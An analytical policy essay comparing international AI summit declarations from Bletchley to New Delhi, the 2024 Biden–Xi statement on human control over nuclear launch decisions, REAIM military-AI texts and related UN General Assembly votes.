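India hosted the AI Impact Summit in the week of 16 February 2026. Observers expected its declaration on Friday, but it came out late on Saturday (Fortune, 2026).

The Indian government organised the text around seven pillars, which it called chakras: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, AI in science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Each pillar has at least one initiative. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, under the AI resources pillar, is a framework for giving more countries access to the basic resources needed for AI. A Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI that other countries could copy, and a Trusted AI Commons does the same for technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The other initiatives include a network of scientific institutions, principles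 for retraining workers and guidance on energy-efficient systems.

The endorsers promised almost nothing about these initiatives. They "take note of" most of them and "recognize" the others, and in diplomatic usage neither phrase is a pledge to take part. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The endorsers agreed to build a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty", and they described the Charter as respecting national laws.

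On security, the declaration's signatories recognised only the importance of secure systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". The closest they came to mentioning a danger was to call a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

The text was mild enough to attract governments that agree on little else: Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* notes that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which probably explains China's thin presence. Neither Beijing nor New Delhi seems to have published the size of the Chinese delegation.

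Published totals of endorsers range from 86 to 91, depending on the date and on which organisations they include. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), on 21 February. Fortune reported these as a single total of 88. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The Belgrade embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it was probably copied between those additions. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, which is the final total without the UN agency.

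### American officials in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, sounded no friendlier to international agreements than Vance had. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He introduced the line as something the administration had said many times. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also presented the rejection of global governance as a theme of his speech.

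He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the two bodies in the Paris statement, for an "atmosphere of fear". He complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and warned that a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies and shut out developing countries. He also advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report, dates the speech to Friday. By Saturday evening the United States had endorsed the New Delhi statement, which is itself almost entirely symbolic.

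Kratsios did not mention the declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even as the administration rejects binding rules and new governance bodies. The administration surely does reject those, but openness to non-binding cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because the US declined the Paris statement, which was also non-binding.

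Two differences seem more important. The Paris endorsers, unlike those in New Delhi, committed themselves to UN bodies that would keep meeting after the summit. The Indian text also helped Washington's export drive. Kratsios had come to promote American chips, models and data centres, and he defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, by which he plainly meant American technology. A declaration in favour of wide adoption and national sovereignty was compatible with that pitch, and refusing it would have annoyed a host he was courting as a customer.

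### The four summits compared

The Seoul column covers both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ministers: "severe" risks. Leaders: neither word | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Specific dangers | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, "issues of control" | Ministers: chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Information integrity | None |
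| Testing | Developers should test; governments may build testing tools | Ministers: a role for governments in outside evaluation, shared guidelines | Nothing new | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| International governance | Shared research, another summit, room for national differences | Leaders: G7 code of conduct, network for safety science | Two UN bodies, coordination in international governance | Cooperation that respects national sovereignty |
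| Equity and environment | Bias, help for developing countries | "Inclusive" or "inclusivity" in both titles | Digital divides, gender equality, sustainability, energy use | Access to AI resources, energy efficiency |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed both | Declined | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Not invited to the leaders' session; declined the ministers' statement | Endorsed | Endorsed |

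The differences across the four columns of the American row mostly reflect a change of president. The Biden administration endorsed the strongest language on catastrophic harm, as well as two texts with inclusivity in their titles. Comparing Paris with New Delhi is more useful because the Trump administration made both decisions, refusing the first statement and endorsing the second.

International governance can explain why the US refused the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris statement refers to UN bodies, international frameworks and human rights law, and the New Delhi Declaration mentions none of them. This explanation fits the account of the official who was present for the Paris talks and what Kratsios told the New Delhi summit. Catastrophic harm cannot explain the difference, because neither text mentions it.

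The New Delhi text largely kept the subjects of equity and the environment but changed the vocabulary. It omits "inclusive", "sustainable", "gender equality" and "diversity", which matches the wording that American negotiators reportedly tried to remove in Paris. Its endorsers still supported cheaper access to AI for poorer countries and acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The US accepted both topics once India described them as access and efficiency. It is unclear whether American officials asked for the change or Indian officials drafted the text that way from the start.

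The New Delhi statement also left out the Paris clause on information integrity, so the risk language differed slightly. That clause may have contributed to the US refusal, since Vance spent much of his speech on censorship. But it concerns online speech, and objecting to it is not evidence of how a government rates the risks of engineered pathogens or loss of control.

There is perhaps a four in five chance that the governance and equity clauses were the main reason the US refused to sign in Paris. This estimate allows for the small sample of two statements and for other differences between the summits. The administration had been in office for three weeks at the Paris summit and for a year at the New Delhi summit, and it wanted different things from France and India.

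No host in this series presented the Trump administration with a sentence like the one from Bletchley, so the summits don't directly show whether it would have accepted one. Kratsios's remark about "speculative risks" suggests that in February 2026 it would not have. He also included climate and equity among "risk-focused obsessions", so American officials of this period who complained about risk often meant something other than catastrophe.

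## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions

The civilian summit texts did not cover nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and in separate readouts both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials spent more than a year getting China to accept this statement, although few people would dispute it.

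### From Woodside to Geneva

The proposal came from the United States. Before the two presidents met in November 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Under such a requirement, a machine cannot complete an action unless a person takes part.

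Biden hosted Xi that month at Woodside, near San Francisco. The Washington Times (2024) recalled the following spring that there had been rumours beforehand of a deal to ban AI in various weapons, including nuclear warheads. The meeting ended without a concrete agreement on AI but with a commitment to form a working group, according to *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Sullivan later told the television programme Amanpour and Company that he and his Chinese counterpart had jointly prepared the plan for talks before their presidents approved it.

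Other nuclear diplomacy was going badly. At an arms control meeting the same month, the United States proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China gave no substantive response to any of the three and declined a second meeting. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment already made by the United States, Britain and France. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI."

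The promised AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. They lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). TechCentral reported that, before the talks, an American official ruled out joint research and any negotiation over technology restrictions, and would not say whether nuclear weapons were a priority.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, which is odd for a meeting that *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent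 AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes as focused on military applications.

The official accounts of the Geneva talks do not mention nuclear weapons. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports that the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, records that China supported a leading UN role in governing AI and sternly objected to American restrictions. The two governments agreed on little beyond the view that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

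Four people who attended the meeting told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, similarly writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about restrictions on chips. The attendance lists only partly support that contrast, since the Chinese delegation included two technical ministries and the two American leaders were policy officials. The named witnesses are also all American.

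Accounts of what China said about nuclear weapons differ. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Six weeks later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chhabra had disclosed at a Council on Foreign Relations conference that China did not accept the American policy of keeping AI away from launch decisions. The newspaper quoted him only on the American position and his hope that every country would adopt it, so its report of the Chinese refusal is a paraphrase. Both reports could well be right, because a government can fear an accidental nuclear war and still refuse to accept its rival's wording.

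### How China came to agree

Sullivan has given two reasons for Chinese reluctance. The first is that Beijing distrusts American proposals to reduce risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral statement would open a visible gap between Russia and China, as he wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). President Vladimir Putin was in China on a state visit two days after the Geneva talks, and he and Xi agreed to deepen their partnership.

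Speaking at the same conference as Chhabra, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China avoided any discussion that might suggest limits on its growing arsenal, but that it might talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. A pledge about who gives the order to launch does not limit the number of warheads.

Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse a REAIM text with similar wording, and reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position. He answered that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now, adding, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps" (White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He would not speak for Chinese decision-making, and neither Chinese account of the meeting explains the decision.

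Several circumstances probably made it easier for Xi to agree to the Lima sentence. It stood alone, without the other clauses of a summit declaration, and he could present it as an agreement between two equal powers. He also had a reason to want a friendly last meeting with Biden, since he was telling the incoming Trump administration that China was ready to cooperate. These explanations are unproven, and the decisive reason may have been something else.

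### The readouts side by side

China's foreign ministry posted its main readout of the Lima meeting at 08:28 on 17 November and a spokesperson's overview about three and a half hours later. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) matches the overview on every AI point.

| Point attributed to both presidents | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
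|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prudence and responsibility in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| More international cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence on nuclear launch decisions is the best supported of the contested points, because it appears in all three texts in almost identical words. The line on military AI is slightly less well supported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) lists it among the "common understandings" of the meeting, which suggests that Washington did not add it alone, but the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe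 Biden in Lima* (2024) leaves it out. It would have been hard for the two governments to arrive at such similar phrases without settling them beforehand, and Sullivan did not dispute a reporter's remark that the two sides had obviously negotiated the agreement in advance.

Both governments also said the United States co-sponsored Resolution 78/311, the Chinese-backed text on capacity-building, so American support went beyond letting it pass by consensus.

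The statement's sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The link to AI comes from the surrounding sentences and from how officials and reporters later described it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the words "instead of AI", so Chinese state media interpreted the sentence as Sullivan did. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) interprets it that way too.

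Many summaries make the statement sound stronger than it is. In the two readouts, the presidents "affirmed" or "stressed" the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not promise to do anything. Yet McGuire writes that the two countries agreed a human "would always" make the decision. The Los Angeles Times goes further and describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which covers much more than the decision to use a weapon.

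### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

In American doctrine, nuclear command and control means the president's authority and direction over nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes this from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a term people often use loosely for the whole system. AI could be used at any point in the chain of people and machines behind a decision to use nuclear weapons.

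1. **Sensors and early warning.** Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. AI could pick a real launch out of noisy data faster than an operator, or report one that never happened. The Lima sentence leaves this open.
2. **Analysis.** Software could combine many sensor feeds to estimate the size of an attack or to locate the other side's forces. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could help to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. The sentence leaves this open too.
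3. **Advice.** A system could draft options for a leader, rank them, and predict how the adversary would respond to each. The sentence does not rule this out, provided that a person still chooses.
4. **Authorisation.** Someone with the legal power to do so orders the use of a weapon. This is the one step that the sentence clearly covers.
5. **Transmission of the order.** Communications networks carry the order to the forces, and crews check that it is genuine. If an AI system forged an order or wrongly validated one, weapons could be used without any human decision. That outcome would contradict the sentence, but the presidents said nothing about how to prevent it.
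6. **Delivery.** Crews launch the weapon and it flies to its target. AI could plan the route, and in principle it could change the target on the way. Whether a new target counts as a new decision is unclear.

The gaps matter most when time is short. The Arms Control Association notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. Suppose software reports an attack, estimates its size and recommends one response, and a president has five minutes to check any of it. If the president gives the order, a human has controlled the decision in the sense of the Lima sentence, even though the software has determined nearly everything the choice depended on.

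Automatic retaliation is another hard case. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which can reportedly launch missiles if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A leader who switched on such a system in a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance. That would not satisfy a strict reading of "human control", since nobody would decide at the moment of launch. The two governments have not published an interpretation of the phrase.

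The sentence also does not address how AI could push two nuclear powers towards war before anyone considers a launch. Sullivan worries that military AI could shorten the time for decisions and accidentally trigger a conflict or an escalation. AI that makes hidden missiles easier to find could also lead to war by giving their owner a reason to fire them early. Only the separate line on prudence in military AI touches on these dangers, and it contains no specific requirements.

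### What each state's policy already said

The American position was at least two years old. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* committed the Biden administration to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covered the analysis and advice a president receives as well as the transmission of the order, so American policy already went well beyond the Lima statement. It still allowed AI to support those steps, as long as a person took part in each critical action.

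The United States added to this policy before and after the Lima meeting. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum barring the use of AI to bypass launch protocols. Section 1638 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law that December, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards named in the section are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

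Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls that provision the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the posture review came earlier, and Encode is an advocacy group that helped write the provision. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the provision's official heading as a "Sense of Congress", a label Congress usually uses for nonbinding opinions. Encode also explains that the policy permits AI in early warning and strategic communications, so Congress endorsed roughly the same limit on AI as the presidents had.

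Some legislators wanted a firmer rule. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, summarizes her March 2026 bill to prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. She would have had little reason to propose this if existing law already clearly forbade it.

China's published nuclear policy centres on a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Liang and Kuramitsu report that Beijing continued to reaffirm this promise in the spring of 2024, and that Xi wrote in *Le Figaro* that nuclear weapons must not be used. China had made no equivalent public statement on AI and launch decisions at that time. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, an AI expert at CNAS, told Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that the United States had pledged a human in the loop in 2022 and that China's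 military had not. According to an NPR report in WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China first made the statement in Lima.

No first use bears on the question indirectly, because a state that only retaliates can wait until an attack is certain and so has less need for software that decides in minutes. But it must be sure that its weapons and chain of command would survive a first strike, and worry about this led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. American officials also doubt that China's behaviour fits its no-first-use promise, because the Defense Department expected the number of operational Chinese warheads to double from 500 to 1,000 by 2030. How China would use AI in its nuclear command is not publicly known.

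### Whether Lima changed anything

Sullivan is the main advocate for the statement's importance. He told reporters in Lima that he saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. In his view the statement showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing, and he later called it "a breaking of the seal". He negotiated it, so he has a stake in its reputation. McGuire's judgement that it was a "sensible and important step" is more telling because he does not share Sullivan's enthusiasm for talks with Beijing.

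MacCarthy and Schonander think the statement changed much less. They argue that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and announced this at a convenient meeting, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Scharre had suggested something similar six months before Lima, when he described strict human control over nuclear weapons as "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI.

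The statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons seems to have changed little in US policy, since it committed Washington to less than the US posture review already did. It is plausible that it changed little in Chinese practice either, as nobody has produced evidence that China planned to automate launches. But it did change what China was willing to say. Beijing had reportedly refused the idea in May, and by November its foreign ministry had published it as President Xi's position. The gain is modest, but other governments can now quote that position back to China, and Chinese officials who oppose automation can quote it to their own generals.

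McGuire doubts that the gains can extend to other areas. He says nuclear launch is probably "a class of one", because both governments would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. Unlike the Lima sentence, an agreement on AI safety would probably constrain China's development of the technology. Sullivan hoped the next administration would build on Lima, but he told reporters he had no assurances from Trump's team, and he later said the team had shown little interest until the spring of 2026.

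The presidents did not define "control", "decision" or "use", and they set up no inspections, exchange of information or follow-up meeting. Verification would be exceptionally hard. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but cannot easily count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. They would also need access to some of each state's most secret systems, and even then they would struggle to tell whether a launch officer was judging the computer's proposals or simply approving them.

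The lack of verification would ruin an arms control treaty, because each side gives up something valuable and fears the other will cheat. It matters less here if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both states would keep a human in charge regardless. The lack of definitions is probably the more serious flaw, because each government could let AI do most of the work before a launch order and still believe it had kept its word.

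Any leader who wants to keep control of a nuclear arsenal has a reason to have a person make launch decisions, whatever that leader thinks of misaligned AI. Xi's endorsement of human control over launches is therefore consistent with his officials' dismissal of runaway AI at Geneva. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. If he is right, Beijing was more worried than it admitted, but neither the Lima statement nor the broader claim about human control that followed in November 2026 is evidence of that.

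## Military AI declarations and United Nations votes

Nine weeks before Lima, China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, the text of the second REAIM summit. The Blueprint included a broader version of the same principle, calling for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text, and both declined the third. At the United Nations, the United States went from supporting resolutions on military AI to opposing them after a change of president, while China's votes seem to have barely changed.

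### The Hague Call to Action, 2023

According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the first REAIM summit had its origin in 2021, when Dutch MPs used a motion to press their ministers for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Call to Action of 16 February 2023 was much weaker than a treaty. Its endorsers pledged "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems" and agreed to exchange good practices. The Dutch hosts also announced a Global Commission to clarify what counts as military AI and set out conditions for governing it.

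In the statement, the United States and China agreed on little more than that people should be accountable for what military AI does. According to Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, human rights experts and academics complained that the statement did not address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that could kill without human intervention, or the risk of an AI escalating a conflict.

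Reuters reported that the United States put forward its own framework at the summit and that China recommended working through the UN. China nonetheless endorsed a text from another forum.

### The American declaration and its missing sentence

The American framework was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued on the day of the Hague call. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the declaration's twelve guidelines. Most concern sound engineering and clear responsibility, such as legal reviews, trained operators and testing throughout a system's life. Under one guideline, states should build systems that they can switch off if the systems behave in unintended ways. This is the closest the declaration comes to addressing loss of control.

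Another guideline asked states to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had made nearly the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear posture review.

At first no other government publicly signed the declaration, according to Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. The State Department then negotiated a new version, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) sets out the new text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the new version. It has ten measures, and the negotiators moved the guideline on further talks to a separate list of commitments and cut the sentence on nuclear weapons.

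Depp says the clause on human control was cut because many signatories felt that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimise them. These governments therefore objected because they dislike nuclear weapons, not because they wanted machines to launch them.

There is no sign that China has ever endorsed the declaration. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* called China "notably absent" in November 2023. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the endorsing states' first meeting, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The United States wrote the text and ran the meetings, so China had an obvious reason to stay out whatever it thought of the ten measures.

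Depp wanted the United States to pursue the nuclear sentence elsewhere, preferably among the five permanent members of the Security Council. The sentence reappeared in Seoul six months later.

### The Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024

Endorsers of the REAIM (2024) Blueprint recognised that AI might help armed forces protect civilians, but might also lead to an arms race, miscalculation or a lower threshold for conflict. They wanted policymakers to pay particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, software that advises commanders, and cyber, electronic and information warfare. They agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that the search for responsible practice should not hamper research.

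In the first half of the fifth paragraph, the endorsers stressed the need to stop AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors". This goes further than the statement on chemical and biological weapons that ministers made at the AI Seoul Summit in May, which covered only non-state groups.

The second half contains the nuclear clause, in almost the same words as the American declaration of February 2023. The drafters added that it applies "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", probably to satisfy governments like those that had objected to the clause in 2023. South Korean officials acknowledged that the document covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

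The American endorsement is unsurprising because the text closely followed existing American policy. China gave no immediate reason for declining. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). That headline overstates what the Blueprint does, because the document bans nothing and its nuclear clause takes up half a paragraph.

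At least four passages could have put Beijing off:

- **The reach of the nuclear clause.** Actions that "inform" a nuclear decision include early warning and intelligence analysis, where a military might well want to use AI.
- **Controls on access.** The endorsers called for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. Chinese officials could have read that as approval of American restrictions on chip exports, although the same paragraph protects "equitable access" to civilian AI.
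- **The American declaration.** The nineteenth paragraph acknowledges it, alongside UN discussions and other initiatives.
- **The use of force.** The endorsers wanted measures on "human judgement and control" over it, and China had abstained the year before on the first UN resolution about autonomous weapons.

The first two explanations seem the most likely, though a general reluctance to commit is also possible. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that, according to experts, China had signalled to the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided official and direct pronouncements.

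### The A Coruña Pathways to Action, 2026

The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, later than planned. The hosts wanted to put the principles of the first two texts into practice, and the text REAIM (2026) published is much more practical than the Blueprint. Its endorsers invited states to keep audit trails, test systems against defined uses, appoint a national official for responsible military AI, and investigate incidents. They also suggested that states share information on legal reviews, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and explore visits to each other's centres of excellence "where feasible and consistent with national security".

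The Pathways text has no clause on nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the Global Commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise their use, and finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. The endorsers listed "loss of control" among the risks of military AI. They also anticipated advances that might outpace the methods for checking systems, including artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) and "even Artificial Superintelligence", which would surpass people. The Blueprint contains none of these terms. Because they take up only two phrases in the 28 paragraphs of Pathways, a government's refusal to endorse the text is almost no evidence of its view on them.

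According to Waldersee, 35 of the 85 attending countries endorsed the text on the closing day. A later list from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 countries, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not the United States or China.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have given a reason for not signing. Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. These comments concern dozens of countries that did not sign and may not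 apply to the United States or China.

The standards are a weak explanation for the American refusal, because many of them, including legal reviews, training, rigorous testing and good documentation, already appear in the 2023 declaration. The sections on sharing information and working through international bodies were a more likely obstacle for an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The text also narrows the possible reasons for China's refusal, because the nuclear clause and the paragraph on controlling access had both been removed.

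### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has voted every year on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on AI in the military domain since 2024, and it voted on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025. The results below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Subject and year | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (Resolution 78/241) | 152–4–11 | In favour | Abstained |
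| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Almost certainly in favour | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 in committee | Probably against | Probably abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Military AI, 2024 (Resolution 79/239) | 159–2–5 | Very probably in favour | Very probably in favour |
| Military AI, 2025 (Resolution 80/58) | 166–5–5 in committee | Against in committee | Probably in favour |
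| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 (Resolution 80/23) | 115–8–44 in committee, 118–9–44 in the Assembly | Against in committee | Very probably abstained |

The "probably" entries for 2025 are inferences. On autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the vote totals for 6 November. The United States opposed the other two AI texts that day, so it likely voted against this one too. China probably abstained, as it had in both previous years, because it had no evident reason to change. On military AI, only ten states voted against or abstained, and China was probably not one of them because it had very probably voted yes a year earlier.

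The autumn 2026 total comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Results on the other two subjects are unconfirmed.

The two military AI resolutions provide the clearest comparison for the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both under the same title, and the American position reversed within a year. The main change on the American side was the president, but the text had also changed to request a three-day exchange among governments in Geneva. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that this meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026 and was the first on the subject under UN auspices. The administration similarly refused the Paris statement, with its new UN bodies, and accepted the New Delhi text, which had none.

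Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command, which was worded more firmly than any of the REAIM texts. In the draft, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are totally eliminated. The preamble describes elimination as the only absolute guarantee against their use, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

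China very probably abstained on this text. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter on UN disarmament debates, does not list China among the opponents in committee.

France also voted against Resolution 80/23, although it had joined the United States and Britain in a statement promising human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants to automate its arsenal. The resolution's demand and disarmament language are enough to explain opposition from states that intend to keep nuclear weapons, and the American vote and Chinese abstention both fit that explanation.

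China prefers to work through the UN but has not reliably supported UN texts on weapons. It has backed the broad resolution on military AI and withheld support from those on particular weapons. The United States continued to resist binding rules on autonomous weapons last month in Geneva, at a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The parties agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. It does not name China, but the conference decides by consensus, and China also accepted the compromise.

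### China in Seoul and Lima

China's change of position between 10 September and 16 November 2024 is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. But several things besides the forum changed, so the shift does not show that Beijing cared more about who asked than about what they asked for.

| | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Biden–Xi statement, Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of human control | All actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
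| Authors | South Korea and its co-hosts, with a nuclear clause in American wording | The two governments |
| Other clauses | Twenty paragraphs on military AI, from proliferation to data | A few sentences on AI risk, cooperation and prudence in military AI |
| Audience | About 100 participating countries, with Russia not invited | Each other, then the world through separate readouts |
| Form of support | A place among some 60 names on the host's list | A text from China's own foreign ministry |
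| Level | Government delegations | Presidents |
| Timing | Before the American election | After it, at Biden's last meeting with Xi |

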